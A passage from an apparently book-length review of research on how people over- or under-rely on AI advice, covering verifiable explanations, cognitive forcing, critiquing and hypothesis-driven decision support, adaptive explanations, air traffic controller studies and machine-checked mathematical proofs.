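A loan officer gets no such help from a list of feature weights. Suppose a program recommends refusing a loan, and its weights show that the applicant's debts counted heavily against her and her steady job slightly in her favour. The officer may agree that debts and jobs matter and still not know whether this applicant would repay. The weights describe how the program reached its answer, and the answer can be wrong even when the weights look sensible, as in the pneumonia example. A program can also reach a right answer for a bad reason. If a program that looks for lung cancer highlights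 a smudge outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from the beginning.

Chance adds a further difficulty with loans. Two applicants may look identical on paper, yet one repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, an officer who follows the same advice both times relied on it well once and badly once, though she had no way to tell the two cases apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge her by whether she had reason to expect the machine to do better than she would. That is fairer to the officer, but it requires her to know how well the machine does on such loans, and she can't learn that from the weights.

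A drawn route can prove that a maze has an exit, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the person must decide which is nearest. A route to one exit proves that it can be reached, but not that the other two are farther away. They expect that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would. Much professional advice is like the question of the nearest exit. A doctor may be able to confirm that a treatment is safe without being able to confirm that it is the best one available.

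### Do the experiments fit?

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five where it did, the person and machine together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not.

Three apparent exceptions remain. Two come from Bansal's experiment, on product reviews and admission questions, and the third comes from a task in which people classified images with the help of similar pictures. In all three, people given explanations did better than either people or the machine alone. But people also did so when they saw only the machine's answer and its confidence, so this advantage can't be attributed to the explanations.

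The weak point is that Fok and Weld sorted the explanations into verifiable and unverifiable themselves, after the results were known. They put written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions in both groups, and the ones they counted as verifiable came from systems that people could interact with. The sorting would be more convincing if other people had rated the explanations before seeing each experiment's results.

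The 2026 experiment on admission questions comes closer to an independent test. Bansal's short arguments failed on this task, but a language model's explanations raised people's accuracy above the AI's own. The same task can evidently be easy or hard to check, depending on what the explanation contains. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree. They think a line covering 90% of the route through a maze would probably still help.

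Balakrishnan's forecasters are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's claim. They did better once they knew which features an algorithm used, although this gave them no way to verify any forecast. Fok and Weld could reply that their claim concerns explanations of single recommendations. They accept that people can do well by knowing where a machine tends to fail, as when photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. That seems right, but it makes the claim narrower than it first sounds, because an operator can improve on a machine by understanding it as well as by checking its answers.

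Verification also depends on what the person knows. Fok and Weld draw on psychologists' studies of groups solving puzzles. A group could solve a mathematical puzzle if just one member had the right answer, provided that the others knew enough to recognise it. A supervisor who has lost her skills, as Bainbridge feared, may no longer know enough to recognise a right answer.

### When checking is worth the effort

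An operator who can check an answer may still decide not to. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice, and a designer can reduce it by making answers easier to check.

Let s be the time it takes to solve a maze, c the time it takes to check the machine's route, and q the chance that the machine is wrong. Someone who checks every route, and solves the maze only when the route fails, spends c + qs on average. This is quicker than solving every maze if

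c < (1 − q)s

To be worth doing at all, the check must also gain more than it costs. Let b be the value of a right answer in place of a wrong one. Compared with accepting everything, checking pays if

qb > cost of (c + qs)

Some invented times show what follows. The machine is wrong one time in five.

| | Solving every maze | Checking, then solving if the route fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, route drawn on it | 60 seconds | 5 + 12 = 17 seconds |
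| Hard maze, route written out in words | 60 seconds | 50 + 12 = 62 seconds |
| Easy maze, route drawn on it | 5 seconds | 3 + 1 = 4 seconds |

The drawn route saves much time on the hard maze and almost none on the easy one. The written route saves little time, because following it takes nearly as long as finding the way. Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the money at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues usually paid participants $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If a right answer earns a bonus of 50 cents, checking gains 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average, which is worth 30 seconds at that rate. A person should then check the drawn route on the hard maze. If the bonus is one cent, the gain is worth only 0.6 seconds, and she should accept the machine's answer without checking.

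The researchers tested these ideas in five experiments with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer and half also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall. The next table gives the estimated reduction in overreliance from adding the route, on the scale of their statistical model, not in percentage points.

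| Size of maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.9 to 2.8 |

The route clearly reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes, where it also raised overall accuracy. The result for the middle-sized mazes is uncertain but consistent with a moderate benefit.

A second experiment replaced the drawing with directions in words, such as "left, up, right, up". People accepted more wrong answers with these than with the drawing, and about as many as with no explanation. The two explanations contained the same information, so the difference must come from how much effort each took to use.

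Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the program's mistakes as obvious as they could by turning the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, and the result is less useful than it looks, because a program that can detect where its route breaks the rules could reject that route instead of recommending it.

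In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes, earning one cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers in the 50-cent half. The drawn route again reduced overreliance, so people don't seem to check only for the money.

The last experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning less with an explanation. The lower offer changed after each choice until it settled. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

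The puzzles were low-stakes, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route. Few real explanations expose errors so reliably. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers don't have many techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task, and added that "maybe we need to build some."

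The account does fit people at work. The breast radiologists who dismissed the software's marks had little time to check them and expected to gain little from doing so. The account fits less well with the five students in Manzey's second experiment who made the effort to check, opening every gauge they needed, and still approved a wrong repair.

### Displays that show the limits of the task

An operator can also check advice against a display of how the task works, without being given the machine's reasons. In ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced for industrial plants in the early 1990s, the designer works out which physical laws and limits govern the task and shows them on the screen. Borst, Visser and colleagues quote a description of such a display as an "externalized mental model". An operator whose own mental model is incomplete can test a recommendation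 against the one on the screen.

The solution space diagram lets air traffic controllers check advice for themselves. Clicking on an aircraft opens a ring around it. Each point in the ring stands for a velocity, with its direction from the centre giving the heading and its distance giving the speed. Each nearby aircraft adds a triangle covering the velocities that would bring the selected aircraft within five nautical miles of it. If the tip of the selected aircraft's velocity arrow lies inside a triangle, the two aircraft are heading for a conflict. *Ecological Interface Design of a Tactical Airborne Separation Assistance Tool* (Van Dam, Mulder and van Paassen, 2008) presents a related display for pilots.

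Here is how a controller could test advice with it. Two aircraft at the same height are 30 nautical miles apart and flying straight at each other, both at 200 knots. Seen from the first aircraft, the second comes closer along a straight line, and it will pass at a safe distance only if that line misses by at least five miles. The smallest safe angle θ satisfies

sin θ = 5/30, so θ ≈ 9.6°

Because the speeds are equal, turning the first aircraft by some angle turns this line by half as much, so the first aircraft has to turn by at least 19.2°. If a machine advises a turn of 15°, the tip of the new arrow is still inside the triangle, and the two aircraft would pass 3.9 miles apart. A turn of 25° puts the tip outside the triangle, and they would pass 6.5 miles apart. The controller can see whether the tip is in the triangle, so she doesn't need the trigonometry or the machine's reasons for choosing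 25°. As with the three exits, the diagram shows that the advice is safe, but not that it is the best available.

The diagram and the machine it checks may use the same data, so one error can affect both. Aircraft broadcast their own positions, and these reports can be wrong by up to 7.5 nautical miles. If both rely on a wrong position, unsafe advice will point into what looks like clear space on the diagram. A controller can still catch the error by comparing the diagram with the radar. Each triangle should point roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, so one that points towards empty sky is a sign of bad data. The mismatch is harder to see in heavy traffic, when triangles overlap, or when the other aircraft is far away.

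In 2017, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether they could make such errors easier to find. Their 16 participants were students and staff who knew the diagram well, but none was a professional controller. All 16 had the diagram, and eight could also click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft responsible on the radar, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. A simulated system gave advice and carried it out after 30 seconds unless the participant intervened. In some runs, one aircraft's reported position lagged 7.5 miles behind its true one, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

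In complex traffic, participants with the links were better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with its position. The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.046, with eight people in each group), and the links had no clear benefit in simple traffic. They also did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice, and both groups accepted a good deal of it.

Much of that apparent overreliance came from the simulator's design, which let participants steer an aircraft only after it had received advice. Many pressed "accept" to get control of the aircraft and then steered it their own way, so a count of acceptances would have overstated their trust in the machine.

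The display's drawback is that showing every safe option gives people more reasons to prefer a different one from the machine's. Participants with the links inspected more diagrams and took longer to respond when simple traffic contained a fault. Some participants in both groups kept adjusting routes that were already good enough. The experiment can't establish how much the diagram itself contributed to any of this, because every participant had it.

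### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics offers the most complete check of all. In November 2026, people had good reason to accept several machine-written results that nobody yet understood.

One of them concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of many more products, with more than six billion for a 13 × 13 grid, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for calculating the determinant. Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, now known as VP ≠ VNP, is that the permanent has none.

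Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later the same day, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes. Anthropic's proof establishes that computing the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least about

exp(k(log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications, for some positive constant k. A fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰, equals exp(10 log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n. So no fixed power of n is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a similar bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

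Anthropic's 70-page paper lists an internal research version of Claude as its author. Anthropic states in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", NDTV reports. The company also published a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs, which is about 73,000 lines long (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). In a Lean proof, every step must follow from earlier steps or from basic axioms by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks each step and stops if one doesn't follow. Checking the steps takes no insight into the mathematics, much as a person can check that a route drawn through a maze crosses no walls without knowing how anyone found it.

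The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written separate versions that are unlikely to share one. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The same method works for proofs too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of roughly 17 million lines that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's model Claude. It proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The organisation that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" in the proof a day after Alpöge announced it.

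A check like this almost removes the problem of the doctor who gave a diagnosis 2% and rejected it. Suppose a mathematician gives a surprising theorem a 2% chance of being true. Suppose also that a machine would produce a proof that passes the checkers for one in ten such theorems if they are true, and for one in a million if they are false. After a proof passes, her belief should be

0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.9995

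Her opinion of the machine hardly matters, because the checkers would reject a bad proof whoever wrote it.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. NDTV reports that Anthropic made this point, noting that Lean checks the statement in the files, which may not capture everything in the paper. Suppose someone defining "circuit" in Lean had accidentally left out multiplication. No circuit could then compute the permanent of even a 2 × 2 grid, since additions alone can't produce the product *ad*. The theorem would be true for a trivial reason, its proof would pass every checker, and Valiant's question would remain open. To catch that mistake, someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* reports that, for the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean organisation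 and a partner certified the statement as well as the proof.

Software has the same gap, and Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify software. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names, and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. A supervisor who can't read the code can still notice that omission if she thinks hard enough about what she wants.

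Most advice to operators cannot be checked this way. Nobody can prove that a borrower will repay, or that a patient will do better on one treatment than another. A blood test may settle a diagnosis, but it can be wrong, and the result may come too late to help the patient.

A proof can also cover only part of the advice. An engineer could prove that a recommended turn keeps two aircraft five miles apart given their reported positions, and a checker could confirm every step. If one of those positions is wrong by 7.5 miles, the aircraft may come too close even though the proof is valid.

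## Changing when advice appears and what form it takes

When nobody can prove that a recommendation is right, the operator's own judgement is often the best check available. That check is weaker if she sees the machine's answer before forming her judgement, because an early suggestion can change what people look at, as it did for the pilots planning flights. A designer can keep the same advice but show it only after the operator has thought about the case. A more drastic change is to replace the recommendation with comments on her own proposal or evidence about each option.

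### Answer, wait or ask

Cognitive forcing uses interface features to make people think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people consider each recommendation instead of applying a general rule about when to follow the machine:

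- **Answer first.** The operator sees only the case and commits to an answer. She then sees the advice and can change her mind.
- **Wait.** She sees the case and a message that the AI is processing it. The advice appears after 30 seconds.
- **Ask.** She sees the case and a button, and gets the advice only if she clicks.

All three should reduce overreliance, because she can form her own idea before she sees the advice. Asking for advice might also reduce underreliance, since people sometimes resist unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea.

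In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI named the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it named the ingredient with the next most carbohydrate, which contained little. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove.

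| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the number of right choices for meals where the AI was wrong. But people without AI did much better on those meals, so wrong advice still did a lot of harm. On the complete task, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not significant.

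Forcing did not raise scores over all the meals, which suggests that it cost people something when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that they then chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Suppose the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved in the same way. Immediate advice would have given a score of

0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 0.08 ≈ 0.69

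and forcing a score of

0.95 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 0.27 ≈ 0.65

So forcing is more useful when the adviser is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one. The experiment does not show whether people should answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it, because the three designs did not differ significantly.

*To Trust or to Think* also compared people by their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy mental effort. In the half of the sample that enjoyed it more, the share who followed the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% with forcing. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think. That holds for the complete task, but both halves chose the right ingredient significantly more often, by 21 and 17 percentage points.

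Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. Those who enjoyed mental effort liked them less (3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.75) and trusted the AI less, although they had benefited the most. A commentator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such obstacles more readily than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand effort.

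Another kind of cognitive forcing gives people part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected mistakes in short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People in both tasks could check the advice against the network or text in front of them, so partial explanations may have worked less well because they gave people less help with checking.

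### Faces and student records

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether forming a judgement before seeing the advice helps. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition program that was correct for 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the program's answer, and did so for 27% of the pairs. They agreed with advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. But they made more mistakes on pairs where they didn't ask and the program would have been right, so overall accuracy stayed about the same.

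In another experiment, the program always showed its answer, and people could ask to see how similar it rated the two faces. Those who asked were less likely to follow the advice. Kokje and colleagues think people ask for an answer when they are undecided, and for a similarity rating when they already doubt the answer they have.

The last experiment used a version of answering first. Its 86 participants judged some pairs on their own and saw the program's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They judged other pairs with the program's answer visible from the start. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of decisions.

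| | Advice visible from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice that they saw | 6% | 41% |
| Accepted wrong advice that they saw | 28% | 16% |
| Ended up disagreeing with the program when it was right, all pairs | 6% | 4% |
| Ended up agreeing with the program when it was wrong, all pairs | 28% | 38% |

The top two rows fit the researchers' conclusion that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. However, the two rows involve different kinds of advice. Advice that is always visible mostly confirms what people would have said anyway, so they rarely reject it. In the delayed version, people saw only advice that contradicted them.

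The pattern reverses when the analysis includes every pair. People who answered first disagreed less often with correct predictions and agreed more often with wrong ones. On 26% of the pairs that the program got wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so no advice appeared and nothing prompted them to look again. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between delayed advice (93.2%) and immediate advice (92.3%).

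In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) counted overreliance over all cases, as in the bottom row of the table. Their 298 participants used students' grades and background to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four of the students. About half saw the AI's answer at once. The other participants made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's answer, whether or not it matched theirs, and decided again.

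The researchers' statistical model shows that the two-step procedure significantly increased overreliance (p = 0.001), with or without explanations, although they summarise the result as no evidence that the procedure reduces it. They suggest that people who had already put effort into a first choice were then more open to the AI's suggestion.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from what they counted. The number of options also matters. If there are only two, anyone who gets a case wrong when the AI does has made the same mistake as the AI. Answering first can't prevent that, and seeing the AI agree may make the person more confident. With the ten ingredients in the meal task, a person's own mistake would match the AI's less often, which may help explain why forcing did better there.

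The evidence on the screen may also have mattered. When the program contradicted people in the face-matching task, they could look at the faces again and often tell which answer was better. They changed their answer 59% of the time when the program was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. People predicting whether a student will graduate can't settle the question by looking at his grades again. Neither task involved professionals, who may behave differently. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists were less likely to agree with an AI if they had answered first.

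Independent first answers can also be useful when nobody sees the advice, because they can be combined with the machine's answers. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one trained examiner's judgements of faces with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also reports that combining independent judgements makes people and AI more accurate together. Someone still has to choose the rule for combining them and decide who is responsible for a result that neither party reached alone.

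### A machine that criticises the operator's answer

In a critiquing system, the operator proposes a solution before seeing any advice. The program then reviews her proposal, points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives (Hagglund, *Introducing expert critiquing systems*). This should reduce overreliance because she has already done the work herself. It may also reduce underreliance, because a criticism of one step in her own reasoning is easier to consider than a complete solution she would never have thought of.

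One such system helped technologists in blood banks, who have to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. They mix a sample with red cells that carry known markers and see which cells react. If cells with a certain marker don't react, the technologist can often rule out the antibody to that marker. If she rules one out when the results don't justify it, a critiquing program could point to that step. She could then check the objection by looking at the results again, without needing to understand how the program would have solved the whole case.

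Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, found that across four cases, technologists with the critiquing system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than technologists without it (p < 0.000005). But the comparison group had no decision support, so the experiment doesn't show whether criticism works better than a recommendation.

A critiquing program also raises no objection when it makes the same mistake as the operator. The last face-matching experiment in effect used a very simple critiquing system, which objected without giving reasons, and the mistakes it shared with people went unnoticed. An operator may take the program's lack of objection as approval, as radiologists may have done with unmarked mammograms.

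### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what someone is thinking of doing, then gives the evidence for and against that option and any alternative. When Miller described them to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

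Miller argues that most decision aids recommend an answer and then justify it, and that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. A clinician using such an aid has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and whether the machine's reasoning is sound, and the aid's explanations mostly concern the second question. Miller wants machines to help with the diagnosis instead, an approach he calls evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven support.

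His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. The doctor chooses one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. She sees that the lesion's colour, its position on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine the other diagnoses and make her own decision.

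This design should reduce both errors, because it gives no recommendation to accept or reject. It should also encourage people to look for evidence against their favourite answer. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one explanation did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

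Miller intends the method for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to consider. He accepts that it will probably take more mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The shortlist is also a kind of advice, and an incomplete one could mislead a doctor, as the incomplete list misled some military planners.

A program can calculate such evidence with a "weight of evidence", which compares how common a feature x is when a hypothesis h is true with how common it is otherwise:

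weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a third of houses sell for a high price. If 40% of those houses and 10% of the others are very well built, very good construction has a weight of log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39, using natural logarithms. If 10% of high-priced houses and 30% of the others are old, age has a weight of log(0.1/0.3) ≈ −1.10. If the two features are independent within each group, a very well-built old house has a total weight of 0.29, which raises the chance of a high price from 33% to 40%.

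In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the machine's answer and the evidence about it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence about all three price levels but no answer. The third group made better decisions than either of the others. They were less likely than the first group to give the machine's answer when it was wrong, and slightly more likely to give a different one when it was right.

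Overreliance is still possible in this design when the answer is hidden, because people can work it out from the weights. The three price levels were equally common in the data, so the level with the largest total weight is the machine's answer.

Later tests have been less favourable. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions, and participants made limited use of the evidence. They had to request it, whereas Le's participants were shown the evidence for every option, which may explain some of the difference.

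The newest test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), had 290 people judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no help. Three groups saw an AI recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had the evidence and the tools but no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

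Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller then looked at how much evidence people needed before they said that the theme was present. They calculated this threshold as

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of sets with the theme in which a person says "present", F is the same share for sets without it, and Z converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A lower c means that the person says "present" on weaker evidence.

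All three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold for saying "present" compared with no help. The drop was 0.19 for a recommendation alone and 0.34 for a recommendation with an explanation. For example, someone who says "present" for 50% of sets with the theme and 7% of sets without it would say it for about 58% and 10% after a drop of 0.19, but would be no better at telling the two kinds apart. In a criminal investigation, investigators would identify more guilty people but also accuse more innocent ones.

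Without a recommendation, the threshold fell by only 0.09, which was not a significant change. Benk and Miller therefore favour hypothesis-driven support for keeping people's standards of evidence stable. But the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is small given the uncertainty in each figure. People without help were also very cautious. If missing a theme is as bad as seeing one that isn't there, and half of the sets contain the theme, the best threshold is zero, so the recommendations moved people in a useful direction. Whether the change is a harmful bias depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

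### Changing the help as trust changes

Every design so far treats operators who distrust the machine the same as those who trust it completely. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried giving these two groups different help. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed written cases. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and answered again. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

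These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, doctors accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When it disagreed and was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% if it was higher.

The adaptive design changed what participants saw after their first answer:

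| Last trust rating | What appeared with the AI's answer | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Reasons why the answer might be right | Underreliance |
| 5 to 8 | Nothing extra | – |
| Above 8 | Reasons why the answer might be wrong, or a 10-second pause before the final decision | Overreliance |

One-sided reasons usually make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong, so this design gives supporting reasons when trust is low and people accept too little. The paper measures inappropriate reliance as the share of wrong advice accepted plus the share of correct advice rejected. Supporting reasons when trust was low reduced inappropriate reliance by 9–38% and improved final accuracy by 10–19%, depending on the task and the AI. Counter-arguments when trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance by 19–36% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. The paper's headline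 figures of 38% and 20% therefore come from different treatments, and both cover only the problems where trust was very low or very high and the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

Giving the same reasons on every problem worked less well, and giving supporting reasons every time made the doctors less accurate. The pause also helped when trust was high. When trust was low, it did not help to show a 10-second message before the advice saying that the AI was thinking. The message gave people no new information about the advice.

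Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. With the adaptive design, the share of correct answers that people rejected at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and the share of wrong answers that they accepted at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. The adaptive design may itself have changed people's trust, so the moments of low or high trust in the two groups may have involved different people or problems, which weakens these comparisons.

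To work outside the laboratory, the design has to know how much the operator trusts the machine at that moment. In the experiments, people simply reported it after every problem, which would be a nuisance for a radiologist with 100 patients a day. The researchers therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. One method starts at 0 and updates its estimate after each problem:

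new estimate = r × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if wrong) + (1 − r) × old estimate

With r = 0.3, two right answers raise the estimate to 0.51, and one mistake then lowers it to 0.06. For new participants, the five methods' estimates correlated only 0.25 to 0.51 with the trust that people reported. None of the methods was good at detecting moments of low or high trust. The best score was equal to that of a method that misses half of those moments and is wrong in half of its detections.

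Most of these methods also require information about whether the AI was right, and the participants whose trust they were estimating needed it too. A stock planner might wait months for that information.

Even a perfect measure of trust would not be enough, because the design must also account for whether the trust is deserved. The simulated AI was right about 64% or 71% of the time, while people working alone scored 67% on the science questions and 74% on the diagnoses. Very high trust in such an adviser is usually a mistake. Suppose instead that an adviser is right in 90 of every 100 disagreements with a trusting operator, and that counter-arguments reduce her acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30% and of correct advice from 90% to 85%. In those 100 cases, she avoids 2 mistakes and makes 4.5 new ones. With a poor adviser, the supporting reasons would cause the harm, by persuading an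 operator to give up justified distrust.

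## Fitting the advice to the operator, and teaching the operator

Srinivasan and Thomason's design changed only the reasons that came with a recommendation. A designer can instead change the recommendation itself to look more like what the operator would have done anyway. An employer can also teach the operator enough about the task that the machine's advice no longer looks strange.

Researchers in air traffic control have tested matching advice to the operator. They use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely the adviser's solution and reasoning match those the operator would have used. They suspected that controllers reject automated advice on keeping aircraft apart partly because the machine solves the problem differently.

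### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

This is hard to test with a real adviser, because nobody can guarantee that a program will solve a problem exactly as a particular person would. The MUFASA project, which Westin (2017) describes in *Strategic Conformance*, avoided this problem by not using a program to generate the advice. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved simulated conflicts by changing an aircraft's heading or speed. About two weeks later, they worked with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its recommendations were replays of the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half were a colleague's solution, which was also safe but moved a different aircraft or moved it in a different way. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised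 their own work.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and they responded about a second faster to their own. Matching the advice to the controller helped, but controllers still rejected 64 of the 256 recommendations that replayed what they had done themselves.

Controllers rejected about 43% of their colleagues' solutions, but those 64 rejections suggest they would have rejected 25% even if the advice had matched their own approach. The mismatch therefore accounts for only about 18 of the 43 percentage points.

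Westin considers two explanations for the remaining rejections. Controllers may solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, or they may dislike taking advice from anyone. The instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for one they preferred.

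Traffic made as much difference as matching did. Controllers accepted 57.0% of recommendations in light traffic and 74.6% in heavy traffic, perhaps because heavy traffic left them less time to evaluate each one. Higher acceptance therefore isn't always a sign of better judgement. Every recommendation in the experiment was safe, so the results can't show whether a controller would notice a dangerous recommendation that matched her own habits.

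### What counts as a controller's own solution?

A 2015 follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the cause of the rejections. Fourteen Swedish controllers each solved the same conflict four times, mixed in with others. In the repeated conflict, two aircraft were on paths that crossed at a right angle. Seven controllers always sent one aircraft behind the other, four always sent one in front, and three did each twice. But only three of the 14 always turned the same aircraft to the right.

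So a controller can consistently favor one strategy, such as passing one aircraft behind another, but carry it out differently each time. A replay of one past solution may match the strategy but get the details wrong, which could explain why controllers rejected some of the advice in MUFASA.

The researchers then repeated the deception with the false adviser. Together, nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching recommendations (77.8%) and 12 of 18 differing ones (66.7%), but the difference was not significant.

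Five experienced controllers rejected only 1 of 20 recommendations, so matching could hardly have raised the acceptance rate. Two people reported in a questionnaire that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Their acceptances are therefore poor evidence of what they thought of the advice, and an employer who looked only at the log would have seen near-perfect agreement.

The experienced controllers also saw some recommendations labeled as coming from another controller and others labeled as coming from automation. They rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that an operator's sense of how closely advice matches her own solution depends partly on where she thinks the advice comes from.

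### Personal, group and optimized advice

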